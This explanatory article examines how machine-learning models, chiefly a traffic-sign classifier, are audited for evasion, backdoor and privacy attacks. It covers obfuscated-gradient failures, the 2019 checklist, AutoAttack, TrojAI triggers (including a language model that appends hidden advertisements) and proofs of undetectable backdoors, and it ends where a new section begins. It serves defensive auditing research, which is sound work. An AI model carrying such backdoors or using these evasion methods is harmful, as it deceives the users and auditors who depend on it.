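# Missing audit guidelines for backdoor and privacy testing of machine-learning models

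## What does an audit test, and which guidelines are said to be missing?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, rather than from rules written by a programmer. This exposes it to attacks that ordinary software doesn't face. In an evasion attack, someone alters the inputs to a finished model so that it gets them wrong. In a backdoor attack, someone involved in the training plants hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern. Models can also leak private information, because someone who only queries a model may learn things about the records in its training data. Companies and regulators can ask for an audit to find out how well a model withstands such attacks.

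Researchers have published advice on how to run evasion tests and how to notice when the test itself has failed. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* that no similar guidelines were available for backdoors and privacy. If they are right, the gap is serious, because an auditor finds nothing whether the model is sound or the test was botched.

### Audits, red teams and certificates

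An audit, as the term is used here, is a documented examination of a model against stated criteria by someone other than the team that built it. People sometimes also use the word for a red-team exercise, in which a team plays the attacker and succeeds if it finds any way to make the system misbehave. If the team finds nothing, nobody can tell from that alone whether the model is sound or the team missed a flaw. An auditor has to be able to report a clean result and defend it, so she has to record which tests she ran, why she chose them and how she knows they worked.

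Red teams also tend to work with the developer. Fernández Llorca and colleagues mention that they can help make a model robust by attacking it during training and evaluation. The auditor must then use tests that were not part of the training, since a model can learn to resist one attack and remain vulnerable to similar ones.

Certification is a formal decision that a product meets a requirement, and an audit can supply evidence for it. For cars in the European Union, this decision is called type approval. Conventional type-approval rules specify a test under a few conditions and define a pass only for those conditions. The newer European rules for automated driving set requirements across a range of operating conditions, leave the list of test cases open, and let regulators retest production cars. Under both kinds of rules, the certifier needs to know what counts as a pass. An audit report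 without a pass mark is still evidence, but someone else has to decide what its figures mean.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that buys cars on the market and rates their safety, announces its procedures in advance, and manufacturers develop their cars with the expected results in mind. Fernández Llorca and colleagues instead want AI audit tests kept secret, so that providers cannot tune a model to them. Guidelines can still be published under this approach if they describe the method and the auditor keeps the test images, patterns and attack settings private.

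### One classifier, three attacks

A hypothetical carmaker builds a classifier that takes a camera image of a traffic sign and returns a label, such as "stop", "yield" or a speed limit. The carmaker trained it on footage that customers' cars recorded and sent back, and has hired an outside auditor before the new cars ship. Researchers have demonstrated both evasion and backdoors on classifiers of this kind.

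An evasion attacker changes a model's input without changing the model itself. For example, an attacker can add a few graffiti-like marks to a stop sign, designed for a specific classifier, so that the classifier returns "yield" while a human driver still sees a stop sign. The altered image is called an adversarial example. The attack is targeted if it must produce a particular wrong label, such as "yield", and untargeted if any label other than "stop" will do. Fernández Llorca and colleagues want auditors to try both kinds of attack.

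The tester also has to decide how large a change to allow, usually with a norm, which measures the distance between the original image and the altered one. The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ, so limiting it permits sparse marks like graffiti. The L∞ norm takes the largest change to any single pixel, so limiting it permits a faint alteration across the whole picture. According to the same study, there is no scientific consensus on which norms to use for autonomous cars, so the auditor has to justify the choice even in the best-understood of these audits.

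For a backdoor, the attacker must act earlier. By tampering with the training footage, which is called poisoning, the attacker teaches the classifier to return a speed limit whenever a stop sign carries a small yellow square, the trigger. On signs without the square, the classifier does as well as one trained on clean footage. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, observe that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at run time. They add that the attacker can also attack through the source code, particularly where a company outsources training.

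Evasion and backdoor attacks can look alike, since both put a mark on a stop sign. But evasion marks exploit a weakness left by honest training, and an auditor can search for them by computing on the finished model. The yellow square is a backdoor trigger, and it would have little or no effect on an honestly trained classifier. An auditor testing for a backdoor doesn't know whether the model has one, or what color or shape its trigger would be.

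In a privacy attack, the attacker sends images to the classifier and uses its answers to infer things about the footage it was trained on. The attack doesn't cause the classifier to misread signs. In membership inference, the attacker infers whether a particular clip was in the training data. If it was, the car that recorded it belonged to a customer whose recordings the company used. Vassilev and colleagues also list other aims, including reconstructing the content of training records, inferring a sensitive attribute of one record, and inferring properties of the training data as a whole. They classify copying a model as a privacy attack too. Fernández Llorca and colleagues instead treat copying as a loss of intellectual property that is the company's own concern, and reserve the mandatory audit for the privacy of users. From here on, privacy means the privacy of the people in the training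 data.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues use a four-level scale to grade how real these threats are for cars on the road. At level I, researchers have shown the weakness in a type of model that cars use, but on an unrelated task such as face detection. At level II the task is relevant to driving, at level III the demonstration takes place in a vehicle or on a similar testbed, and at level IV a vulnerability has been reported in a car on the road. Evasion with altered traffic signs has reached level III. The backdoor in a sign classifier is at level II, and the one backdoor they place at level III, in a lane-detection system, ran on a small testbed vehicle. They know of no poisoning incident, and of no report of private data leaking directly from an autonomous vehicle. They call it unclear whether anyone could recover video sequences from a model in enough detail to matter, and worry more about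 schemes that combine data from many users to train a new model, where researchers have recovered complete training inputs.

The lack of reported incidents is weaker evidence against backdoors than against most other faults. A backdoored classifier behaves normally until the trigger appears, and even then a single misread sign looks like an ordinary mistake.

### What the auditor can see and what she counts

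An auditor with white-box access can work with the model's weights and internals, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. An outsider who attacks a car will mostly have only black-box access, because carmakers keep their components proprietary. Fernández Llorca and colleagues still call for white-box audits, arguing that an audit should study the worst-case attacker. They conclude that the auditor must be a trustworthy, independent third party with confidential access. They also warn that a white-box attack that isn't tailored to the model can give a false sense of security.

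An auditor with "white-box" access may have less than the term implies. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box as full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the settings of the training run. They put an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the training data in an intermediate class, gray-box. By that definition, an auditor who receives the carmaker's weights without the customers' footage is a gray-box tester. Lacking the footage matters little for an evasion test, since she can bring her own pictures of signs, but it matters a great deal for a privacy test, which is about the footage itself.

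Four figures recur in the results, explained here with invented numbers. Suppose the auditor shows the classifier 10,000 ordinary sign images and it labels 9,800 correctly. Its clean accuracy, called benign accuracy in the 2024 study, is 98%. She then shows it 500 stop signs with the yellow square, and it labels 475 of them as speed limit signs, so the attack success rate is 95%. A model can have both figures at once, so a customer who checks only clean accuracy would accept a backdoored classifier.

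In practice the auditor does not know the trigger, so they rely on a detector, a method that examines a model and flags it as suspicious or not. To measure how reliable those flags are, someone has to run the detector on models already known to have or lack a backdoor. If it flags 36 of 40 models with a planted backdoor and 4 of 40 without one, its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 10%. A detector that flagged every model would score 100% on both, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

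The same two rates apply to membership inference, but they are calculated over clips instead of models. If the attack flags 300 of 1,000 clips that were in the training data and 100 of 1,000 that were not, its true positive rate is 30% and its false positive rate is 10%. To calculate either rate, the tester has to know which clips were in the training data.

### The 2024 claim and where it came from

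The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, held an online workshop on 29 and 30 March 2022 about testing the AI in automated vehicles. Kriston, Hamon and colleagues (2023) summarised the talks in *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles*, and wrote in the introduction that nobody had yet developed a scientifically sound way to audit the decisions of AI systems during driving. They list fifteen invited speakers and six organisers from the Centre. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe these 21 participants as expert academics, but seven of the speakers are listed with affiliations outside universities, including the car supplier Valeo, the German cybersecurity office BSI and the American accident investigators of the NTSB.

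The claim about guidelines is the judgement of a few specialists, not a finding of the 21 workshop participants. A smaller group examined each area in more depth after the workshop. The statement of contributions in the later journal version credits the cybersecurity analysis to Kathrin Grosse, whose workshop talk was about how practitioners see attacks on machine learning, and to the organisers who devised the project.

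One proposed audit structure for the AI components of vehicles has three general criteria. The auditor validates the model's design, including the correct use of data, the choice of methods and the reasons for any defence. She also tests how robust the model is within the larger system and whether the defences work. The first criterion matters most when a developer relies on a formal guarantee, as happens with privacy, because the auditor then has to check that the guarantee fits the application. The rest of her work depends on the threat.

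| Threat | Need for an audit | What the auditor runs | Sanity checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Useful | Targeted and untargeted attacks | Cited from earlier work |
| Backdoor | Needed for any production model | Several detection methods that differ in their heuristics and assumptions | "Currently unavailable" |
| Leakage of users' data | Needed | Attacks from the research literature, to estimate the leakage | "Currently unavailable" |
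| Copying of the model | Optional, as the owner wishes | Left open | Not discussed |

The audit should happen before deployment, and again after a significant model update or an advance in attack techniques. Since a vehicle contains several AI components, the auditor may test each one separately and then all of them together, or test the whole system first and examine individual components only if it fails. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that there is little research on auditing such combined systems.

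They then list what an audit report should contain: the reasons for choosing these attacks or assessments, with their parameters and norms; the accuracy with and without an attack, or the performance of the assessment, with the settings used; the results of basic sanity checks, which check that the test itself works; and the components involved. For evasion, they could take such checks from earlier work, such as checking that the attack succeeds more often when a larger change is permitted.

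The paper states twice that guidelines for backdoor and privacy testing are missing. Section 4.2.2, on implementing audits, cites guidance by Maura Pintor and colleagues on evasion attacks that fail even though the model is vulnerable, and adds that "there is no equivalent work regarding privacy inference attacks or backdoor detection failures". An auditor whose backdoor detector finds nothing therefore has no published guidance for checking whether the detector failed. Section 4.2.4, on audit reports, describes sanity checks for evasion and then states that "similar guidelines for backdoor testing or privacy assessments are currently unavailable". Audit reports therefore have no equivalent checks to include for two of the three attacks.

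Testing tools do exist, and the same study lists ten software libraries as of December 2023. One of them, BackdoorBench, offered 12 poisoning attacks and 15 defences, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox had 16 attacks on privacy or intellectual property and 41 for evasion. An auditor of the sign classifier could have downloaded either and obtained a result the same day, but she would have had no published standard for judging whether the result was meaningful.

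Directly after the second passage, the paper says that privacy tests are possible in theory, because membership inference should be more accurate on a model that overfits (one that has memorised its examples too closely). This seems to suggest a sanity check in which the auditor overfits the classifier on purpose and sees whether the attack does better. But the paper adds that such tests are often impossible because the model owner's training data is not available. It is not quite clear whether this refers to the sanity check or the privacy test as a whole, but the obstacle is the same in both cases, since an auditor who does not know which clips the carmaker used cannot mark the attack's answers right or wrong. The proposal already demands confidential access to the model's internals, so it is odd to accept this obstacle. Owners may have good legal reasons for withholding customers' footage,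 but then the problem is mainly a term of access, which the parties to an audit could negotiate, and only partly a gap in the science.

The journal version, published in *European Transport Research Review* in July 2025 (Fernández Llorca et al., 2025), repeats both passages and the remark on training data, changing only the reference numbers. It does update other parts. For instance, it describes the EU's AI Act as law in force, where the earlier version described a proposal. But the table of libraries is still dated December 2023, the month the manuscript was submitted. The repetition is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked again for guidelines in 2025, and several bodies have published guides since the claim was first written.

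The claim that these guidelines were missing was a credible report from people who know the field and had looked for something to cite, but an absence is hard to prove. Fernández Llorca and his co-authors relied on expert opinion, which they name as a limitation, along with the lack of empirical data, in a section they added for the journal. They describe no systematic search for guidelines. They focused on vehicles and mostly on vision models, so they could have missed advice written for, say, medical records or language models. The claim also leaves open what would count as a "similar" guideline.

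### Four questions for any guideline

A document can have "guideline" in its title and still contain no steps that the auditor of the sign classifier could carry out. Four questions distinguish usable guidelines from the rest, and the 2024 audit structure can serve as a first example.

1. Does it name the attack? "Test for security" is too vague. The auditor needs to know what the attacker wants, what he can change and what he can see: a stranger who queries the classifier from outside, for example, or a supplier who handled the footage. The 2024 structure names the types of attack and discusses access, but leaves the particular attacker to the auditor.

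2. Does it set out a procedure? Two competent auditors who follow it on the same classifier should do roughly the same things, with the same number of models, clips or images, and record the same settings. For backdoors, the 2024 advice to try several detection methods with different assumptions is sensible and far too loose for that.

3. Does it give sanity checks? When the detector reports no backdoor, the auditor should have some way to show that it would have reported one. The 2024 structure has such checks for evasion only.

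4. Does it state an acceptance criterion? This is the result, fixed before the test, that counts as a pass. Without one, the carmaker can read an attack success rate of 4% as a triumph and a regulator can read it as a recall. The 2024 structure sets no pass mark for any attack, evasion included, so on this point evasion testers have no advantage over anyone else.

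## How did evasion testing get its guidelines?

Most of the advice that auditors can follow today on evasion testing comes from earlier tests that wrongly found a defence to be robust. Researchers would propose a defence against adversarial examples, attack their own defended model, find that it held up, and publish the result. Other researchers then broke the defence. The original attack had often been too weak or had malfunctioned.

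### Seven of nine defences

An attacker with white-box access usually relies on the gradient, which shows the direction to change each pixel in an image to increase the model's error. The most popular attack of this kind, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves all the pixels a small step in that direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats, trimming the change whenever it exceeds the permitted limit. If the gradient is missing or misleading, PGD fails to find altered images that fool the model, and the tester may conclude that the model is robust. But such images can still exist, and an attacker with a better method can find them.

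Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common this was. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed resistance to white-box attacks without a formal proof. Seven appeared strong because their gradients were unusable. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, while keeping to the limits on the attacker that each defence's developers had set. Under the new attacks, a model using any one of the six defences on its own classified at most 9% of images correctly.

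The gradients failed for three reasons, and the attackers found a way around each. Some defences included a step with no usable slope, such as rounding the pixel values, so the attackers computed the gradient using a smooth approximation of that step. Other defences added randomness, which the attackers averaged out over many runs. The rest passed the image through a long internal loop that made the gradient vanishingly small or extremely large, so the attackers reformulated the problem to remove the loop.

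The two remaining defences both used a form of adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on adversarial examples. The better of them still got 47% right on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Athalye and colleagues noted that its authors had already run every test they themselves recommended for spotting a bad gradient. They listed five warning signs:

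- a one-step attack beats a repeated one;
- a black-box attack beats a white-box one;
- an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient missed;
- a larger permitted change doesn't raise the success rate.

### The 2019 checklist

A year later, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) included these signs in a much longer checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Two of its nine authors had also helped break the defences in the 2018 paper.

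Fernández Llorca and colleagues cite this paper for their evasion sanity checks. They repeat two of its checks: an attack's success should rise with the size of the change, and accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing when the change is large. They also want an audit report to resemble the detailed evaluation the paper describes. For attacks that fail on vulnerable models, they cite *Indicators of Attack Failure* by Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021). Their discussion of cybersecurity doesn't cite the 2018 paper, although that paper has close counterparts to both checks.

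According to the checklist, a tester should first state what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The checklist then covers checks on the attack itself, four of which matter most here.

An attack should succeed more often when it is allowed to change the input more. An attacker who may alter each pixel by up to 8% can also make any change that a 4% limit allows, so they can't do worse. If the success rate falls as the limit rises, or stays flat well below 100%, the attack is probably stuck or badly tuned.

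When the permitted change is very large, accuracy should drop to the level of chance or below. An attacker who may change every pixel by half the brightness range can turn any picture into a plain grey rectangle, and no classifier can tell which sign it used to show. With no limit at all, the attacker can replace the stop sign with a picture of a different sign, and accuracy should reach zero. If accuracy stays higher than this, the attack used in the test is failing even where success is guaranteed.

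White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones, because a white-box attacker can always ignore the model's internals. If a black-box attack does better, something is probably hiding the gradient. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the two attacks image by image, since averages can hide a group of images on which only the black-box attack succeeds.

An auditor should also adapt the attack to the defence. Suppose the carmaker compresses every camera image before it reaches the classifier. If the auditor attacks the classifier without the compression and then compresses the altered images, most of them may no longer fool it. But a real attacker would take the compression into account. Carlini and colleagues consider a test without such adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility".

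An invented example illustrates the first three checks. An auditor has 1,000 sign images, 25 for each of 40 kinds of sign, and tests the classifier with a gradient-based white-box attack and a black-box attack. The permitted change is the most that any pixel's brightness may change, as a share of the full brightness range.

| Permitted change | Accuracy under white-box attack, first run | Accuracy under black-box attack | Accuracy under white-box attack, repaired |
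|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 1% | 92% | 93% | 71% |
| 2% | 91% | 88% | 44% |
| 4% | 91% | 76% | 12% |
| 8% | 92% | 55% | 1% |
| 16% | 91% | 24% | 0% |
| 50% | 90% | 2% | 0% |

If she had tested only at 2%, the first run would have given an accuracy of 91% under attack, and the carmaker could have advertised that figure. The whole column shows that the test is broken, because accuracy barely moves between 1% and 50% and even rises slightly at 8%. The last row proves it, because at 50% the attacker could have turned all 1,000 images into the same grey rectangle. The classifier would then give every image the same label, which would be right for only 25 of them, or 2.5%, so a working attack could not have left accuracy at 90%.

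The black-box column suggests the cause, since from 2% upwards the attacker who can't see inside the model does better than the one who can. The auditor looks for a step that spoils the gradient, finds that the classifier rounds its pixel values, and repairs the attack with a smooth approximation of the rounding. Accuracy at 2% is now 44%. This is still only an upper bound on the model's robustness, because a stronger attack might push it lower.

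A curve that falls smoothly to zero therefore proves less than a flat one, because an attack that stops too early can produce such a curve and still leave it 20 points too high at the limit that matters. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the success rate goes up. They also recommend combining results per image. If one attack fools 40 signs out of 100 and another fools 40 different ones, the model has failed on 80 signs, though each attack has a success rate of only 40%. They advise anyone who invents a new attack to try it first on a model known or designed to be insecure, to confirm that it can succeed at all.

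Carlini and colleagues warned that following the list without thinking would probably do harm. They called its items neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation, and said that some of the strongest defences of the time didn't satisfy every item.

### From advice to software

Defences kept failing after the checklist was published. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports attacks on thirteen more. The researchers read each paper for reasons why the defence might still be vulnerable, studied its code, and redesigned their attack until it worked. According to Pintor and colleagues, all thirteen defences had appeared after the 2019 guidelines and had overstated their robustness. Some of the defenders had tried adaptive attacks of their own, so ignorance of the advice was only part of the problem. Attacking one's own work properly also takes skill and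 persistence, which a checklist can't provide.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to remove the tester's judgement from evasion testing. They had seen papers follow the guidelines and still get the evaluation wrong, which they blamed on the lack of a protocol that worked without retuning for each defence. They therefore built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to choose.

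Two of the four attacks are improved versions of PGD, called Auto-PGD. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and a poorly chosen one can make the attack fail. Auto-PGD starts with large steps and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the error, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far.

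Croce and Hein also changed the measure of error that the attack tries to increase. The gradient of the usual measure, cross-entropy, shrinks towards zero as the model's confidence in the right label approaches 100%. A developer can multiply all of a model's raw scores by 1,000 without changing any of its decisions, and the computer may then round the gradient to exactly zero. Their alternative subtracts the highest wrong label's score from the right label's score, then divides the result by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change this ratio, so scaling the scores no longer hinders the attack. The other two attacks in the set search in different ways, and one is black-box.

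Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured a lower accuracy under attack than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Although AutoAttack needed no tuning to do this, they proposed it only as the minimum test for a new defence.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, then used AutoAttack as the standard test for a public leaderboard, with more than 120 evaluations of image classifiers. They exclude models with zero gradients, random components or an internal optimisation loop because they know of no standard test that works reliably on such models. Much the same features had misled testers in 2018. They also flag results that look unreliable and invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. According to Pintor and colleagues, a result is flagged when the black-box attack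 beats the gradient-based ones, which automates one of the 2019 checks. The carmaker's classifier might not qualify for the leaderboard because of its rounding step, and its auditor would have to design an attack by hand.

Pintor and colleagues developed a way to diagnose a failing attack, whereas AutoAttack provides a stronger one. They describe six failures and give a measurement for each, so that software can detect them.

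| What went wrong | What the software detects | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is missing | It is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use a smooth approximation |
| The gradient is noisy | The error varies by 10% or more under tiny random changes to the image | Average over many random changes |
| The attack throws away its own success | An earlier image fooled the model, but the final one doesn't | Keep the best image |
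| The attack stopped too early | The error was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | Take more or larger steps |
| The attack ignored part of the defence | The image fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Redesign the attack |
| The search is stuck | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Redesign the attack |

Pintor and colleagues discovered that the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, could discard successful attacks. A tester could run the standard attack from a standard library, produce an image that fooled the model, and never learn that the attack had worked.

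Pintor and colleagues tried the indicators on more than 15 models that handle images, audio or malware. The most detailed results are for seven defended image classifiers, each tested on 100 images. Under the original attacks, the models' accuracy ranged from 32% to 95%. After the researchers fixed the faults the indicators had pointed to, it fell to between 0% and 9%. One of the seven defences compressed its images, but the original attack had targeted the network without the compression. Accuracy fell from 74% to 1% once the attack took the compression into account. The researchers also tested two models whose evaluations they considered sound, one with no defence and one with adversarial training, and no indicator detected a fault.

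The researchers picked these defences because earlier work had shown their evaluations to be wrong, so this is good evidence that the indicators can find known mistakes. Their results on six other models, five of them available through RobustBench, are harder to interpret. With Auto-PGD, the "stuck" indicator went off for all six, and the researchers called all six evaluations unreliable. But on five of the models, the unlimited attack had failed on only two to five of the ten images they checked. This shows that the search can get stuck, but not that a better attack would succeed within the small change that the leaderboard permits. The researchers also did not run the whole of AutoAttack on these models.

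Even if no indicator goes off, a stronger attack may still exist, just as software that passes its tests may still have bugs. The last two repairs in the table need an expert, because nobody has found a way to automate them fully.

An auditor must still choose an attack and a library to run it from. *AttackBench* (2024) compares more than 100 attack implementations in over 800 configurations, and very few of them beat the rest. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarise the results for 102 attacks on nine networks, with every attack limited to the same number of queries. They plot each network's lowest accuracy under any of the attacks at each size of change to the input. An attack scores 100% if its own curve matches this one. Auto-PGD scores 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in the AdvLib library and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Cinà and colleagues attribute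 such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the measure of error.

The score is relative to the best attack in the pool, so even 100% would not mean that an attack finds everything. But the gap between the libraries matters a great deal, because two auditors could report "Auto-PGD, CIFAR-10" without naming the library and reach very different conclusions about the same model.

### How standard is the guidance?

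The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series, numbered 24029, on the robustness of neural networks, the type of model used in nearly all the work above. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a 31-page technical report that gives background on existing methods. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is an international standard that covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods, which prove properties of a network mathematically. ISO/IEC list part 3, on statistical methods, as a draft. None of the three scope statements mentions a procedure for running an attack or checking that it worked.

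Formal and statistical methods can't simply replace attacks. A proof that no small change will alter the label is better evidence than a failed attack, but Carlini and colleagues point out that such proofs cover only the particular images examined and often require too much computation, even for networks of modest size. Random sampling works on larger networks but is poor at finding rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas an attacker searches for one deliberately.

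Evasion testers therefore rely on advice and software from researchers, which are standard in the sense that people in the field expect to see them used. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still cites the 2019 checklist for its robustness tests and runs AutoAttack, which it describes as a popular benchmark that emerged in response to that advice. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. But no standards body has turned the checklist into a requirement, and the researchers who wrote it explicitly advised against using it to decide whether an evaluation is good enough, which is roughly how a certifier would want to use it.

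They also wrote it for researchers who publish defences, and some of it is poorly suited to an audit. They list releasing the model and its source code, so that others can repeat the attack, among the items whose neglect can invalidate a result. Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as attacking them. An auditor with confidential access to the carmaker's classifier can't publish it, so she will need another way to let a second expert check her work.

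Of the four questions for any guideline, the checklist handles naming the attacker well and sanity checks very well. Its procedure is incomplete, because two competent auditors could design different adaptive attacks on the same classifier and get different figures, and it has no acceptance criterion. RobustBench fixes the permitted change, for example at 8 of the 255 brightness steps per pixel on CIFAR-10, but it only ranks models and doesn't set a pass mark.

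Most of the guidance also concerns images and small changes to their pixels. Carlini and colleagues call an attacker limited to such changes "highly limited" and a poor match for real threats, but defend testing against one as a useful minimum, since a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. But a sign classifier could resist every faint alteration on the leaderboard and still misread a stop sign with four stickers on it. The tests on malware and audio suggest that the failure indicators work beyond images, at least where the attack follows a gradient. Text is harder because an attacker can change a pixel by 1% but must either replace a word or leave it alone. An auditor of a language model therefore has to decide what counts as a larger change before she can draw the accuracy curve.

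## Why do the evasion checks not carry over to backdoors and privacy?

There are at least four possible reasons why evasion testers have sanity checks but testers of backdoors and privacy don't. The checks may rely on something that only evasion tests have. Detecting backdoors may be mathematically impossible. There may be no agreed definition of a backdoor. Or researchers and companies may have cared less about backdoors and privacy. A guideline for backdoor testing would be pointless if detection were proved impossible, but worth writing if the problem had only been neglected.

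### A search with no guaranteed hit

The most useful evasion checks rely on the fact that a working attack must eventually succeed if it is allowed to change the picture enough. The auditor can also confirm each success by looking at the picture. If it still shows a stop sign and the classifier returns "yield", the classifier is wrong, regardless of how it was trained.

A backdoor search has no setting at which it must succeed. A perfect detector and a broken one both find nothing on a clean classifier, so an auditor can't tell them apart by running them on that classifier alone.

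She also doesn't know what to look for. In 2019, IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched a programme called TrojAI to find backdoors, which it calls trojans. Its test builders trained 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes some triggers that worked only on one kind of traffic sign, in one part of the picture or in one colour. Others tinted the whole picture, which causes trouble for detectors that look for a compact patch.

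The planted behaviour varied as well. In models that locate objects, a trigger could make an object disappear from the output, add one that wasn't there, or shift its outline. One language model answered the user's question correctly and then added an advertisement for an invented product. An auditor who searches for a small patch that turns one label into another could miss all of these.

The table takes four of the 2019 evasion checks and asks what would become of each.

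| Evasion check | In a backdoor search | In a membership inference test |
|---|---|---|
| A larger permitted change raises the success rate | A larger patch also fools clean models | No direct counterpart, since the attacker doesn't alter the clip |
| With no limit, the attack always succeeds | Nothing guarantees a hit on a clean model | Nothing guarantees a hit on a model that doesn't leak |
| White-box access does at least as well as black-box | Holds in principle, but needs models whose status is known | Holds in principle, but needs clips whose status is known |
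| The attack takes account of the defence | The tester has to plant a backdoor designed to escape the detector | Carries over |

The first row is the most misleading because the auditor would see the curve she expects. Reese and colleagues report that large patches had high success rates on both clean and backdoored sign classifiers. A success rate that rises with patch size therefore shows that the search can find weaknesses, but not that it would find a planted trigger.

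Privacy leakage is difficult to test for another reason. Measuring it requires comparing two models, and the auditor has only one. Suppose the classifier is 97% confident about a clip of a stop sign half covered in snow. If a classifier trained without that clip would have been only 40% confident, the 97% reveals that the clip was in the training data. If it would also have been 97% confident, the sign is just easy to read. The auditor can't tell which is true from the finished classifier alone. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what training produces, is defined using the same comparison.

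A correct guess about one clip proves very little either, since a coin toss would be right about half the time. The auditor can avoid retraining the classifier by comparing clips the carmaker used with similar ones it didn't, but only the carmaker can tell her which are which.

Laboratories that test blood for a virus have much the same problem. A negative result could mean that the patient doesn't have the virus or that the test has stopped working, so the laboratory also tests a sample known to contain the virus. A backdoor auditor could similarly run her detector on a model in which she has planted a backdoor. Success would show only that the detector can find backdoors like the one she planted, which is a serious limitation given the variety of backdoors in TrojAI. It would still be a sanity check, and guidelines could in principle describe how to do it.

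### What cryptographers have proved

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, study the case where a client pays a dishonest company to train a model. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. Roughly, a test is efficient if it finishes in a realistic amount of computing time.

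Their black-box result shows that the company can turn any model into a backdoored version that nobody can distinguish from the original by sending inputs and reading outputs. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Few people would doubt this, since phones use such signatures to check that an update came from the manufacturer.

Their white-box result is more surprising, because the backdoor is undetectable even to a tester who can see the architecture, the weights and the training data. The company has to use the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data, and controls only the random numbers that the algorithm draws. The proof assumes that a certain problem related to lattice-based cryptography is hard to solve. It also covers only specific algorithms that learn over random features, where the model draws its internal features at random and then learns how to combine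 them.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a sufficiently skilled attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient test will find. Their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is broader than the proof, which leaves open how many real backdoors are of this kind. The white-box proof doesn't cover the carmaker's classifier, because that classifier learns its features from the footage. The black-box proof covers it only against a tester who can't look inside the model, which is a good argument for giving auditors the weights.

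The attacker in these proofs, the company, is also unusually powerful because it controls the training run or the finished model. Someone who can only slip altered pictures into the footage can do much less. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) claims that the backdoors such a person plants are of a different kind.

Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2024) give a more hopeful picture in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, where they treat detection as a game:

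1. The attacker starts with an honest function, which stands for the model.
2. The attacker receives a trigger, drawn at random from the ordinary inputs.
3. The attacker changes the function so that it gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on nearly all other inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the changed function with the trigger, and has to say which.

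They call a class of functions defendable if the defender can win with high probability. With unlimited computing power, this depends essentially on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender wins if the share of inputs on which the attacker changes the answer is small compared with one divided by the VC dimension. With limited computing power, the defender can still win efficiently for every class that can be learned efficiently from examples. But no efficient defence exists for the class of all programs of moderate size, assuming that a strong form of code scrambling is possible.

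The game is easier for the defender than an audit would be. The attacker in the game has to accept a random trigger, whereas a real attacker can choose one, such as the yellow square. The defender also sees the suspicious input, as a monitor running inside the car would. An auditor who examines the classifier before the cars ship has no such input.

Neither paper settles whether an auditor can detect a poisoned deep network of the kind companies train. The sign classifier might resemble the learnable classes, where defence is possible, or the arbitrary programs, where it isn't. The proofs also don't give an error rate for any real detector or a way to check one.

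The impossibility results limit what passing a test can mean, but they don't make testing useless. Evasion testing has a similar limit, since Fernández Llorca and colleagues call a complete search for vulnerabilities possible but impractical. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, if the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. The impossibility results also can't explain why nobody had written guidelines earlier, because they appeared in April 2022, a few weeks after the Joint Research Centre's workshop.

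### Backdoors that nobody planted

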